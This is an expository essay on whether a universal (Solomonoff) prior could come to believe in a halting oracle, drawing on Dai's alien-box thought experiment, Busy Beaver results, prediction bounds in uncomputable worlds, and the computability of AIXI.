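Nobody has built a hypercomputer or found one in nature, but we can still ask what a reasoner should believe if somebody offered to sell one. A halting oracle would pose a different problem from a quantum random number generator, whose fair coin flips have no pattern to learn. The oracle's answers can be described exactly in a few words, yet no program produces them all.

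### The crystal ball and the alien box

In *Crystal Ball Theory* (2004), the logician Harvey Friedman imagined that visitors from space had left a crystal ball in the Nevada desert. The user types in a Turing machine with at most 100 rules, and within moments the ball shows HALTS or DOES NOT HALT. According to a message, the first 1,000 answers are guaranteed, and any attempt to break the shield will destroy the contents.

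Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, pointed out that the limit of 100 rules avoids the conceptual problems of hypercomputation, since an ordinary program could store the answers for the finitely many machines that small. He worried instead about whether people would trust the ball. He believed he could write a machine within the limit that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above two is the sum of two primes) is false, and he doubted that anyone would accept the answer DOES NOT HALT as a proof.

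In *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) imagined an advanced civilization that contacts Earth and reports that some fundamental laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens say they can make black boxes that solve the halting problem, at a rate of one question an hour. They provide a free sample and offer more at a reasonable price, but forbid anyone to open a box to see how it works. Earth's best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the aliens' claim. Many people are ready to buy boxes for their families. But the artificial intelligence that guards Earth against interstellar fraud was programmed with a universal prior. It declares that halting oracles have probability zero, attributes the sample's perfect record to chance, and forbids the sale.

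The probability is zero because M contains only computable hypotheses, and Bayesian updating never gives weight to a hypothesis that starts with none. The remark about chance is less accurate, because after a long run of correct answers, computable imitations of a halting oracle would hold nearly all the weight. The AI should then conclude that the box is a very good imitation, not a lucky guesser.

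Dai objects that no evidence could convince the AI that the box is genuine, whereas people would eventually be convinced. He never says whether the box is in fact genuine.

### A constant of nature

A variant from a later online discussion has no aliens. Physicists arrive at a theory of everything with one free parameter, say the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. They work out many of its binary digits, and someone notices that these match the Turing number, whose digits encode the halting answers, under some natural numbering of the machines. Every digit that mathematicians can check fits, but they cannot check some of the 0s, which stand for "never halts". It would be odd to assign zero probability to the obvious explanation, that the constant really does encode the halting answers.

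The constant is harder to explain away than the box, because its digits were fixed long before anyone thought of Turing machines. The box's seller may have studied the customers and prepared answers to the questions they were likely to ask.

The match would have to be very long, though. Physicists know the real constant to about one part in ten billion, or 33 binary digits. A random constant would match 33 given digits with a probability of about one in 8.6 billion, so a match would be striking. But if the numbering starts with the smallest machines, the first 33 have at most two states, and any of them that halts does so within six steps, so 33 digits couldn't distinguish a constant that encodes which machines halt from one that encodes which machines halt within six steps.

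### The case against the prior

The oracle hypothesis is simple to state and makes definite predictions, any of which could fail. In ordinary science, surviving such tests is a reason to believe a theory. Whether physics is computable is also an open empirical question, and a prior that gives one answer zero probability rules that answer out before any data are collected.

In a later post, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai observes that an agent with this prior could never realize the prior is wrong. Dai asks how we could tell whether such a mind is defective, as it seems to be.

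The objection also has a finite version, which does not require belief in a completed infinity. Suppose tests have shown that the box is right about every program of up to S bits. Dai estimates that, however large S is, the AI would assign a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10³⁰, to the box also being right about every program of up to S + 100 bits. But a person who had seen the box succeed on every program of up to a million bits would surely expect it to succeed on programs a hundred bits longer.

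The AI doubts that the box would get a perfect score on an astronomical number of questions. The AI can still predict nearly all the answers correctly one at a time, since M predicts even an uncomputable sequence about as well as any computable method does.

The cryptographer Hal Finney, who defended the universal prior, conceded in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005) that we should not base a theory of what exists on it unless we are absolutely certain that halting oracles cannot exist.

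### The case for an imitation

A computable mimic could store a list of answers, or it could run each program for K steps, for some large K, and report "never halts" if the program has not stopped by then. In the discussion of Dai's post, the computer scientist Moshe Looks said his best guess would be that such a box solves the halting problem for programs up to some enormous size, such as the number of atoms in the universe. The logician Bruno Marchal thought that testing the box would only measure how advanced the aliens' mathematics was.

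In *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2004) had already made the point with a second group of extraterrestrials. They warn us that the first group are charlatans who monitored our mathematics and loaded their device with the answers we can verify. The second group instead offers us an ordinary computer that is 10¹⁰⁰ times more powerful than ours. Chow saw no real difference between choosing to believe one group and choosing to believe the other.

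Finney argued that a trick on this scale would take extraordinary but finite technology, whereas a real oracle would seem to need an actual infinity somewhere inside. Anyone who doubts that the aliens could manage such large numbers should therefore doubt infinitely more that they could manage infinity. Physicists usually treat an infinity in a theory as a sign that the theory has broken down. The schemes in earlier sections give the argument some support, since each needs unlimited time, memory, precision or some other resource. Finney admitted, though, that our disbelief does not rest on observation. That nobody has ever seen an oracle is weak evidence, because people keep discovering new things.

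Friedman thought randomized tests could answer the charge that the crystal ball is a fraud. In *Re: Crystal Ball Theory/more* (Friedman, 2004), he imagines that mathematicians agree on a family of hard problems P(n), one for each 100-bit number n, all small enough for the ball to accept. A government picks values of n at random and offers prizes. Each problem takes about a century of deep work to solve, and after about 100 of them, the ball's answers have matched the mathematicians' every time. Even when an example exists, searching for it would take longer than any computer could run, so the ball cannot have found its answer by running the search until it halted.

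The test would rule out lucky guessing, since the chance of guessing 100 yes-or-no answers correctly is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A list of known results would not help the aliens, because there are about 10³⁰ problems and nobody could predict which ones would come up. But human mathematicians solved every problem in the test, so a device that was merely better at mathematics than we are could have solved them too. The test gives good grounds for trusting the ball on problems of that family, but much weaker grounds for thinking that it does anything uncomputable.

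### What a mimic has to contain

Whether a mimic is more credible than an oracle depends partly on how complicated the mimic has to be. A very simple mimic is enough for small Turing machines. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, so a mimic that uses this number for K is right about every five-state machine started on a blank tape.

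| States | Number of machines | Steps K that suffice | Bits needed to write K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 | 5 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 | 7 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 | 26 |

Asking the alien box about every five-state machine would take 1.9 billion years at one question an hour. Even if it answered every question correctly, the box could be a mimic made of a few lines of code and a 26-bit step limit K. Fewer than 26 bits would be enough, because any larger K works as well, and a round number such as 10⁸ has a shorter description.

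Running a machine and waiting for it to halt stops being practical at six states. Blanchard and colleagues cite a six-state machine that halts only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. The number has a short description, but no physical computer could count that far. They also list six-state machines whose halting was still an open problem in 2025, so nobody could have checked all of the box's answers.

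As programs get longer, K also stops having a short description. Suppose that a K-step mimic is right about every program of up to m bits, and that K has a description k bits long. A program that computes K from this description, counts up to K and then stops is k + d bits long, where d is the fixed number of bits that hold the instructions for counting. It runs for more than K steps, so the mimic wrongly reports that it never halts. The program must therefore be longer than m bits, so k + d > m, and the description of K needs more than m − d bits.

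An argument in Chaitin's *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* extends to any mimic of the box, whatever its design. Suppose a mimic gives the right answers for all programs of up to m bits. Someone could use those answers to run the programs that halt, collect everything they print, and then print something that is not in the collection. No program of m bits or fewer can print that, but the mimic combined with short instructions for this procedure can, so the mimic must contain at least about m bits.

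About m bits are also enough. As *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains, a mimic needs only the number of programs of up to m bits that halt. It runs them all in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. There are fewer than $2^{m+1}$ such programs, so the count fits into m + 1 bits. The first m digits of Omega would also be enough.

A mimic this compact would be impractically slow, because it has to wait for the slowest program that halts. A faster mimic could look up its answers in a table, but the table takes space. Under the Bekenstein limit, a one-kilogram box a metre across can hold about 10⁴³ bits, enough for a plain table of all programs of up to about 140 bits. Fast, correct answers about much longer programs would therefore be evidence against a plain table inside the box, though the box could be a terminal for a larger machine elsewhere. The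 universal prior doesn't depend on speed, so for the AI only the mimic's length matters.

### The odds

We can compare the two explanations within a single prior by adding the hypothesis "this box is a halting oracle" to M with a weight of $2^{-c}$. Here c is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis in a language that has a word for halting, and it does not depend on how many questions anyone asks.

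Suppose the box has answered correctly for every program of up to m bits. A genuine oracle was certain to do this, so its hypothesis keeps its whole weight. The computable hypotheses that also got everything right have a combined weight of about $2^{-m}$. The odds in favour of the oracle are therefore about

$$\frac{2^{-c}}{2^{-m}} = 2^{\,m-c}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 50. After a perfect score on the five-state machines, the 26-bit mimic still has about 2²⁴, or 17 million, times the oracle's weight. The two have equal weight at m = 50, and at m = 100 the oracle has about 10¹⁵ times the mimic's weight. Without the extra hypothesis, the oracle's weight is zero for every value of m.

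Someone who finds a huge computer more credible than an infinite one could multiply the mimics' prior weight by a million. This moves the point of even odds by only 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The mimics would stay ahead forever only if their combined weight fell more slowly than $2^{-m}$, and M already gives mimics as much weight as any prior that a program can approximate from below, up to a constant factor. Finney's infinite scepticism therefore amounts to giving the oracle zero weight.

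The calculation needs a very large or very well-chosen set of questions. Chaitin notes in *The Halting Probability Omega* that the answers to N halting questions contain only about log₂ N bits of information, because knowing how many of the programs halt is enough to recover all the answers. Asking one question an hour for a million years would produce 8.8 billion answers, but a mimic could reproduce them from a 33-bit count of the programs that halt.

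Questions about Omega are far more efficient. Suppose a program adds up the weights of halting programs and stops if the total passes one half. Whether it halts gives the first binary digit of Omega. A similar question with a threshold of one quarter or three quarters, depending on the first digit, gives the second, and so on. The alien box could answer a hundred such questions in just over four days, which would yield 100 digits that no program much shorter than 100 bits can print.

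The most demanding assumption is that the answers were correct. A genuine oracle would give the recorded answers with probability 1 if they are all correct and 0 if any is wrong. To update on the record, a reasoner has to know which is the case, and for hard programs nobody does. The scientists in Dai's story know only that they have found no mistake. A K-step mimic could also produce a record in which they find no mistake, as long as nobody can show that one of the tested programs halts after more than K steps.

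Proving the answers does not remove this difficulty. According to Chaitin, it takes an N-bit theory to determine N digits of Omega. Suppose the scientists can prove all the recorded answers from a theory that takes t bits to write down. A mimic about t bits long could then contain the same theory and search for the same proofs. The verified answers can therefore favour the oracle by a factor of at most about $2^{\,t-c}$, however many there are. To get stronger evidence, the scientists would have to trust answers they had not verified.

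### Probability zero and rational belief

Dai's story shows that the universal prior gives no weight to a hypothesis that people can state, understand and imagine coming to believe, but not that people would be right to believe it. Most people's intuitions about evidence come from cases where they can check a sample of predictions and assume that the rest are similar. With a halting oracle, the answers that people can check may be just the ones that a mimic can easily get right. Dai left open whether induction cannot be formalized, whether nobody has yet found the right formalism, or whether our intuition is wrong.

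In his first reply, Finney drew the opposite conclusion from the same story. He argued that if we really believe in the universal prior, the aliens must be cheating, and a world in which they are honest is no more worth considering than a logical contradiction. This is consistent, but the comparison is too strong, because an oracle machine is a coherent mathematical object. The undecidability of the halting problem shows only that no Turing machine can solve it.

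The odds calculation gives a reason to prefer a prior with some weight on the oracle. Such a prior can still favour mimics while the evidence is weak, whereas M favours them regardless of the evidence. But adding halting oracles to the list would not satisfy Dai, because the aliens could return with a box that solves the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle, and the wider prior would give that box zero probability.

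The AI's refusal to allow the sale is harder to defend than its disbelief. Even a mimic that had passed every test would be an extremely powerful computer, and Finney remarked that it would probably be worth the money. An agent with a universal prior could agree and buy one. Dai later returned to this practical question in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, which asks whether an AI that approximated Solomonoff induction might do as well as any other agent we could build, even without what we would consider correct beliefs.

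## Theorems on prediction in uncomputable worlds

The universal prior M gives no probability to a halting oracle, but it may still predict the oracle's answers well. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not establish whether it does, because the theorem applies only to data from a computable process. A simpler theorem holds for any data and compares M with other predictors instead of with the process that generated them.

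### A bound that holds on every sequence

The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so a predictor's total log loss on a string x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to x as a whole. Let ρ be any computable predictor. M is a weighted average of hypotheses, and ρ is one of them, with some weight $w_\rho$. The other terms in the average cannot be negative, so for every string x

$$M(x) \ge w_\rho\,\rho(x).$$

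Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the dominance bound,

$$L_M(x) \le L_\rho(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w_\rho},$$

where L is the total log loss. In other words, M's regret relative to ρ never exceeds a constant. If ρ has a weight of $2^{-100}$, M is never more than 100 bits behind, even if a hypercomputer produces the data.

One simple competing predictor assigns every bit a probability of one half. It has a log loss of exactly n bits on any string of n bits, so M's log loss is never more than n bits plus a constant.

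The bound limits M's total loss, but it doesn't guarantee that M's predictions approach those of the best computable predictor. Versions of M built on different universal machines dominate one another, yet Sterkenburg reports that for any two of them there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes two meanings of "universal". A reliable predictor converges to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. An optimal predictor does about as well as any available method, whatever generates the data. Reliability is useful only if nature is computable, whereas optimality requires that every prediction method anyone could follow is computable, an assumption closer to the original Church–Turing thesis than to the physical one. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence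 of induction, which holds that we cannot show that induction will succeed, but perhaps we can show that it succeeds if any method does.

*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) objected that the universal prior, M, assumes a computable universe. In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the prior is only "trying to beat any computable probability distribution you could put over the universe". A later version of this defence treats M's hypotheses as ways of reasoning about a universe that need not itself be computable. Suppose a person decides that a signal from space comes from a halting oracle and uses it to predict other events. A program that received the same signal could reason in the same way, so M includes that method and can fall behind it by only a constant.

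This reply is right about log loss, but it offers only a relative guarantee. If human reasoning is hopeless in some uncomputable world, M may be hopeless there too. The reply also assumes that people's methods remain computable. Dai asked what would happen if someone could use uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts. A person with a private halting oracle could predict the digits of Omega perfectly, which M cannot do. If the oracle's answers were part of the data, M's hypotheses could use them too.

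### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor is universal in either sense. Given any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by calculating p's probabilities for the next bit and choosing the less likely value, or either value if the two are too close to tell apart. This procedure is computable because p is. But p gives each bit a probability of at most about one half, so it loses about a bit or more at every step and never converges to the right predictions, which means it is not reliable. A computable rival that runs the same procedure predicts the sequence perfectly, so p's regret relative to that rival grows without limit, and p is not optimal either.

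M avoids this argument because it is uncomputable, but that also means no one could follow it. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, widened the class of hypotheses to everything that a program can approximate from below. M belongs to this wider class and dominates it. Its predictions are only limit computable, however, and Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument also applies at that level, with a halting oracle doing the calculations, so M is not the best method of its own kind. The argument applies at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy too. Someone with a halting oracle could therefore calculate M's predictions, but would lack a universal predictor for the sequences that can be produced with the oracle.

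*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a way to avoid this regress. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a randomized program is to print a 1, even if that program consults the same oracle. It may answer at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Machines with such an oracle can define a predictor that dominates every other predictor they can define. Its probabilities add up to 1, unlike M's.

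### Halting answers and the digits of Omega

How well M predicts an uncomputable sequence depends on how much information the sequence carries per digit. One example is the Turing number, whose digits record which programs halt. M's loss on a string is at most the length of any program whose output begins with that string, so if a short program outputs the first n digits, M's loss on them is small.

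Like the mimics in the previous section, such a program can recover all the answers from a count of how many of the first n programs halt. The count takes about log₂ n bits. The program must also know n, which would take about as many bits again. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) avoids most of this cost by rounding n up to a power of two, $2^k$. The exponent k is so small that about 2 log₂ log₂ n bits are enough to write it and mark where it ends. The number of the first $2^k$ programs that halt then takes k + 1 bits. The program prints $2^k$ answers, which begin with the n that matter, so

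$$L_M \le \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + c.$$

For about a million questions (n = 2²⁰), the count takes 21 bits and the exponent 12, so M's total loss is at most 33 + c bits, where the constant c covers the program's fixed instructions. M can therefore give the right answer a probability of one half or less on at most 33 + c questions.

The compression result is known as Barzdins's lemma. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) traces it to a 1968 paper by Janis Barzdins. It also reports that Martin Kummer later found lists of halting questions for which a program that must print exactly n answers sometimes needs about 2 log₂ n bits. M doesn't need these extra bits because its programs may print more answers than M needs.

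Barzdins also proved that for some lists of halting questions, any program that has to finish within a computable time limit needs a number of bits proportional to n. A computable predictor can compress data to about as many bits as its log loss, and decompression takes a computable amount of time. On those lists, every computable predictor's loss must therefore grow in proportion to n, while M's grows only like log n. M does far better there than the dominance bound guarantees, but only because it is uncomputable.

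Omega is very different, because M cannot do much better on it than the bound that holds for any string, a loss of at most n bits plus a constant on the first n digits. M can give a probability above $2^{-k}$ to fewer than $2^k$ strings of n digits, because the probabilities of all n-digit strings add up to at most 1. Given n and k, a program can list these strings by approximating M from below and adding each string when its estimate passes $2^{-k}$. The program then needs only k more bits, for a string's place in the list, to print any of them. If Omega's first n digits appeared on such a list for a k much smaller than n, a program much shorter than n bits could print them, which is impossible. M's loss on Omega is therefore n bits, give or take a term that grows no faster than log n, so on average M does no better than a predictor that treats the digits as fair coin flips.

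These bounds show that the AI in Dai's story does not have to attribute the alien box's success to chance. If the scientists ask about the first million programs in order, a box that guessed at random would answer them all correctly with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, while M assigns the correct answers a probability of at least $2^{-33-c}$. Each time the number of questions doubles, the upper bound on M's loss rises by only a little more than one bit. The AI soon predicts almost every answer confidently, although it never believes that the box is an oracle.

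If the scientists instead ask for the digits of Omega, the AI has no better description of the answers than a series of coin flips. A person without an oracle could not predict the digits any better.

### Coins, copies and partial patterns

Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, considers a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number. That bias may not match any of M's hypotheses, but M does include Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of

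$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

after h heads in n flips. The rule is computable and learns any bias, whether or not the bias is computable. Its expected loss is only about ½ log₂ n bits more than that of someone who knows the bias. This is because n flips reveal the bias only to within about 1/√n, and it takes about ½ log₂ n bits to specify a number that precisely. By the dominance bound, M's extra loss is no greater than that plus a constant. For a million flips, it comes to about ten bits plus the constant. If the bias is computable, M's extra loss stays below a fixed limit for ever.

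M can also use one uncomputable process to predict another when the two are connected. Suppose two boxes print the digits of Omega, which no hypothesis in M can produce, and each digit appears first on the left box and then on the right. One computable predictor treats the left box as a fair coin and predicts that the right box will copy it, so it loses n bits on n pairs of digits. M loses at most a constant more, whereas a predictor that ignored the connection would lose about 2n bits.

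A predictor with a small total loss can still fail repeatedly on particular bits. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) study sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. They use M's own predictions to choose the odd-numbered bits, constructing such a sequence on which M's probability for the correct even-numbered bit does not converge to 1. The dominance bound still holds, so if M's losses on the even-numbered bits keep adding up, M must offset them by predicting the odd-numbered bits better than chance.

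The failure comes from the probability that M loses to programs that stop printing. Solomonoff's normalized version of M avoids it by dividing the remaining probability between the two possible bits:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)} .$$

Lattimore and colleagues prove that this version eventually learns every computable rule that correctly predicts some of the bits, however disorderly the others are. Their proof cuts off each rule-breaking program at its first violation, which makes the program self-delimiting. Such programs have a vanishing share of M's weight as the string grows, so the wrong bit's share vanishes even in ordinary M. When ordinary M fails to learn a rule, almost all the missing probability goes to the possibility that no further bit will come.

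This matters for an oracle's users because they choose the questions and may not choose them by a computable process. The normalized predictor can still learn any computable rule that covers some of the questions, such as the rule that the oracle always answers "halts" for programs without loops.

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the normalized form of M also learns partial rules that involve chance, and this is still unknown. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor does learn them. The rule need only set limits on the probability of the next bit, such as "between 60 and 70 per cent after every 0". If the process obeys the rule, the predictions approach the permitted range with probability one, and the expected sum of their squared distances from it is finite and grows with the length of the rule's description. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to the true probabilities,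 but it doesn't require the rest of the process to be computable.

### The Busy Beaver sequence

Dai looked for sequences that a person could predict better than M. One consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. The fifth run contains more than 47 million ones. A mathematician who recognizes the pattern knows that another zero will always come. Dai argued that M will eventually give too low a probability to another zero as the ones continue.

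Yudkowsky replied by asking the mathematician for the probability, before each symbol, that it will be a zero. If a computable method produces these probabilities, M includes that method and can lose at most a constant to it. The mathematician can't consistently be certain that another zero will come and also think, for every number N, that it probably won't come within the next N symbols. The probabilities of the next zero's possible positions must add up to 1, so for some finite N, more than half of the total falls within the next N symbols. Dai answered that the mathematician doesn't reason like a Bayesian. When a zero fails to appear, the mathematician keeps the Busy Beaver hypothesis and concludes that the next number is larger than expected. That is a sensible way to treat the hypothesis, but it doesn't produce better probabilities for the next symbol.

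M's log loss on this sequence is very small. A program given the number of six-state machines that halt can compute BB(6) and the smaller values. There are 25¹² six-state machines, so that number fits in 56 bits. M's total loss on the first six runs is at most 56 bits plus a constant, even though the sixth run is too long for any physical computer to print.

Dai then found a game in which M does worse. The game uses runs of length BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 pays $2^{-100}$ whatever the next symbol is, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. A person should always bet on 1, because the tiny payments will have added up to far more than 1 by the time the next 0 arrives.

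An agent that uses M will instead bet on 0 whenever M assigns 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that after n ones and nothing else, M assigns a zero a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This is higher when n has a short description, such as 2²⁰, than when n is a typical number of similar size. In Dai's game, the probability rises at points such as twice the length of the previous run, where the agent bets on 0 and wins nothing. When the zero comes in one of the later runs, its position has no short description, so the agent has bet on 1. The agent therefore falls behind the person infinitely often.

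These mistakes do little damage, though. Fewer than $2^{100}$ positions have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the agent loses roughly one unit per run at most, while its winnings soon become enormous. Dai foresaw the objection that the mistakes become too rare and proposed a slower sequence, in which each run length is the smallest number whose complexity, given the earlier runs, exceeds 100 bits. Every earlier position in the run then has a description of 100 bits or less, so an agent using M bets on 0 nearly every time and earns almost nothing. But this sequence is defined with the same measure of complexity that determines M's predictions, so it is close to one an adversary would design to defeat M.

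Dai also argued that a computable player can use probabilities that no one can compute. Suppose the player believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100) and would win BB(101) for correctly betting on 0. No general procedure calculates such numbers, but the player may still be able to prove that this bet has the higher expected payoff. The dominance bound covers only predictors whose probabilities a program can calculate, so it does not guarantee that M's choices will be as good as this player's.

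### Three games

The payoffs determine whether a computable player can beat M. In each game below, the players see the same sequence, which may be uncomputable.

- **Log score.** Players state a probability for the next bit and score the logarithm of the probability they gave to the bit that occurs. By the dominance bound, no computable player can beat M by more than a constant.
- **Betting.** Players start with a dollar and bet any part of their money on the next bit at even odds. A player who gives the bit a probability p of being 1 can bet so that the money grows by a factor of 2p if it is 1 and 2(1 − p) if it is 0. After n rounds, the player has $2^n$ times the probability given to the whole string. M therefore always has at least a fixed fraction of any computable rival's money.
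- **Guessing.** Players name the next bit and win a dollar if they are right or lose one if they are wrong. Here a computable player can beat M by an unlimited amount.

In the guessing game, suppose M always guesses the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, and the actual bit is always the opposite. M then loses a dollar every round. A player who always guesses 0 and a player who always guesses 1 have opposite totals, so at least one of them is level or ahead at any time. In a discussion that Ebtekar (2022) started with *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Tor Lattimore notes that this construction defeats every deterministic guesser, computable or not. Over T rounds, the guesser makes T mistakes and the better of the two constant players makes at most T/2.

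This is compatible with the dominance bound because M's predictions on the hostile sequence approach even odds. Ebtekar gives a short proof. M gives each bit of the sequence a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least n bits on the first n. By the dominance bound, it loses at most n + c, so its losses above one bit per round total at most c. If c is 100, for instance, M can give the correct bit a probability below 0.49 at most about 3,400 times. The game still requires a guess when the odds are nearly even, and the sequence exploits even the smallest difference between the two probabilities.

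A predictor can therefore be wrong in every guess and still have accurate probabilities on average. Ebtekar asked in 2023 whether M's probabilities for 1 add up to roughly the true number of ones on every sequence. For the reflective predictor, Kusum's results show that the average error tends to zero on every sequence. The same holds within narrower ranges of probability. For example, if the predictor keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion of ones after those predictions approaches that range when predictions near its ends are given less weight.

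A guesser can avoid most of the losses in the guessing game by randomizing, provided that the sequence cannot depend on the guesser's coin flips. Flipping a fair coin breaks even on average against the hostile sequence. To compete with every computable player, the guesser can give each one a starting weight and reduce it slightly every time that player is wrong. In each round, the guesser picks a player with probability proportional to its weight and copies its guess. With a suitable rate of reduction, the guesser's expected number of mistakes over a million rounds is less than 5,900 above that of any player with a starting weight of $2^{-100}$. The expected number of extra mistakes grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round tends to zero.

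The square root is unavoidable. If the bits are fair coin flips, every guesser breaks even on average, but the better of the two constant players is on average about 0.8√T dollars ahead after T rounds, or $800 after a million. So no guesser, even a randomized one, can stay within a fixed number of dollars of both players on every sequence.

The difference between the games comes from the shape of the loss. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014) credits Vladimir Vovk with proving that a property called mixability guarantees constant regret. A loss is mixable if a single prediction can always do at least as well as a certain kind of average of other predictors' losses, whichever outcome occurs. According to *Predictive Complexity and Generalized Entropy Rate of Stationary Ergodic Processes* (2012), log loss and squared error have this property, but absolute error does not. Absolute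 error is the relevant loss for randomized guessing, because someone who guesses 1 with probability p is wrong with probability equal to the distance between p and the actual bit.

Unlike M, the randomized guesser may also not be the best member of its own class. *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now* considers weighting all the randomized strategies that a program can approximate from below, but the resulting strategy does not seem to be approximable in this way.

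Yudkowsky suspected that M loses the guessing game only if the environment is an adversary cleverer than the player. M's guesses are indeed nearly as good as possible in computable worlds. Suppose the true process has a weight of $2^{-100}$ and someone who knew the process would expect to make 10,000 mistakes. A bound due to Hutter limits M to at most about 12,500 expected mistakes. M also does well at guessing the answers of a halting oracle, making at most 33 + c mistakes on the first million programs.

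The hostile sequence is uncomputable, because M would learn any computable one, but a halting oracle could generate a sequence like it. If physics permits hypercomputation, someone could therefore build a machine that makes nearly all of M's predictions wrong. Yudkowsky's suspicion may still be right about most environments, but showing that hostile ones are rare would require a prior over uncomputable worlds, which M does not provide.

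## Theorems on AIXI as an agent in such worlds

No Turing machine can run AIXI, so nobody could build it unless physics permitted hypercomputation. But its hypotheses include only worlds that an ordinary program can simulate or approximate from below. If someone did build it, none of its hypotheses would include the physics that made it possible. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environments it considers.

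A single AIXI in a computable environment involves no contradiction. The theory separates the agent from its environment, so a hypothesis takes the agent's actions as given and only has to predict percepts. A difficulty arises when the environment contains something as powerful as AIXI. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, for example, each is part of the other's environment, and neither has a hypothesis that describes its opponent's response to every possible history.

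AIXI's hypotheses include processes whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, but every deterministic environment among them that never ends is still computable. If the next percept is certain, a program can wait until its estimate for one percept passes one half, and that percept must be the right one. AIXI's own choices, however, are not computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

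Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that no version of AIXI is computable. If one were, a program could simulate it and run an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight, say $2^{-100}$. AIXI would learn to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so the future reward it expects from continuing that behaviour would eventually fall below $2^{-100}$. But its expected reward from deviating would still be at least $2^{-100}$, because every percept so far has matched this environment and its weight has not fallen. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the environment simulates it correctly.

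A halting oracle is strong enough to predict the actions of a slightly imperfect AIXI, so someone with such an oracle could actually build a similar trap for that agent. The trap would anticipate every action and never give the agent any reward. The contradiction disappears because the trap is uncomputable and has no weight in the prior. An agent that chose between two actions by flipping a coin would almost certainly escape within a few cycles. This extension of the proof is an illustration, not one of Leike and Hutter's theorems.

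### How strong an oracle AIXI needs

Leike and Hutter classify the versions of AIXI by their Δ level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Δ₁ contains what an ordinary program can compute. Δ₂ contains what a machine with a halting oracle can compute, or equivalently, what is limit computable. Δ₃ contains what a machine can compute with an oracle for the halting problem of machines that already have a halting oracle, and Δ₄ contains what it can compute with an oracle one level stronger. An agent is ε-optimal if its expected reward is always within a small margin ε of the best possible.

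| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition, infinite horizon | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, original definition, fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Agent that already knows its computable, unending environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

These levels are upper bounds. For some choices of universal machine, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI as originally defined, with an infinite horizon, is not limit computable, even if it only has to be ε-optimal. Their lower bounds for the other exact versions don't rule out limit computability.

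One obstacle to computing AIXI's choice of action is that two actions may have equal expected rewards. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate each expected reward to any desired accuracy, so if the two differ, it will eventually determine which is larger. If they are equal, no finite accuracy is enough to establish this, and the machine may go on calculating forever. Either action would do, but a fixed rule for breaking ties can apply only once the machine has established that there is a tie.

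An ε-optimal agent avoids the problem. The machine calculates each action's expected reward to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate, whose expected reward is within ε of the best. This takes only finitely many queries to the halting oracle. An ordinary program can answer them by trial and error, so it settles permanently on that action after finitely many revisions. Leike and Hutter note that ε can also shrink over time at any computable rate.

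The other obstacle is that some of AIXI's hypothetical environments stop producing percepts. The original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that continue for ever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues for ever without further reward. Under this definition, AIXI chooses the second action. The definition also makes AIXI harder to compute, because whether a program keeps producing percepts for ever is a Π₂ question, which a halting oracle cannot decide in general.

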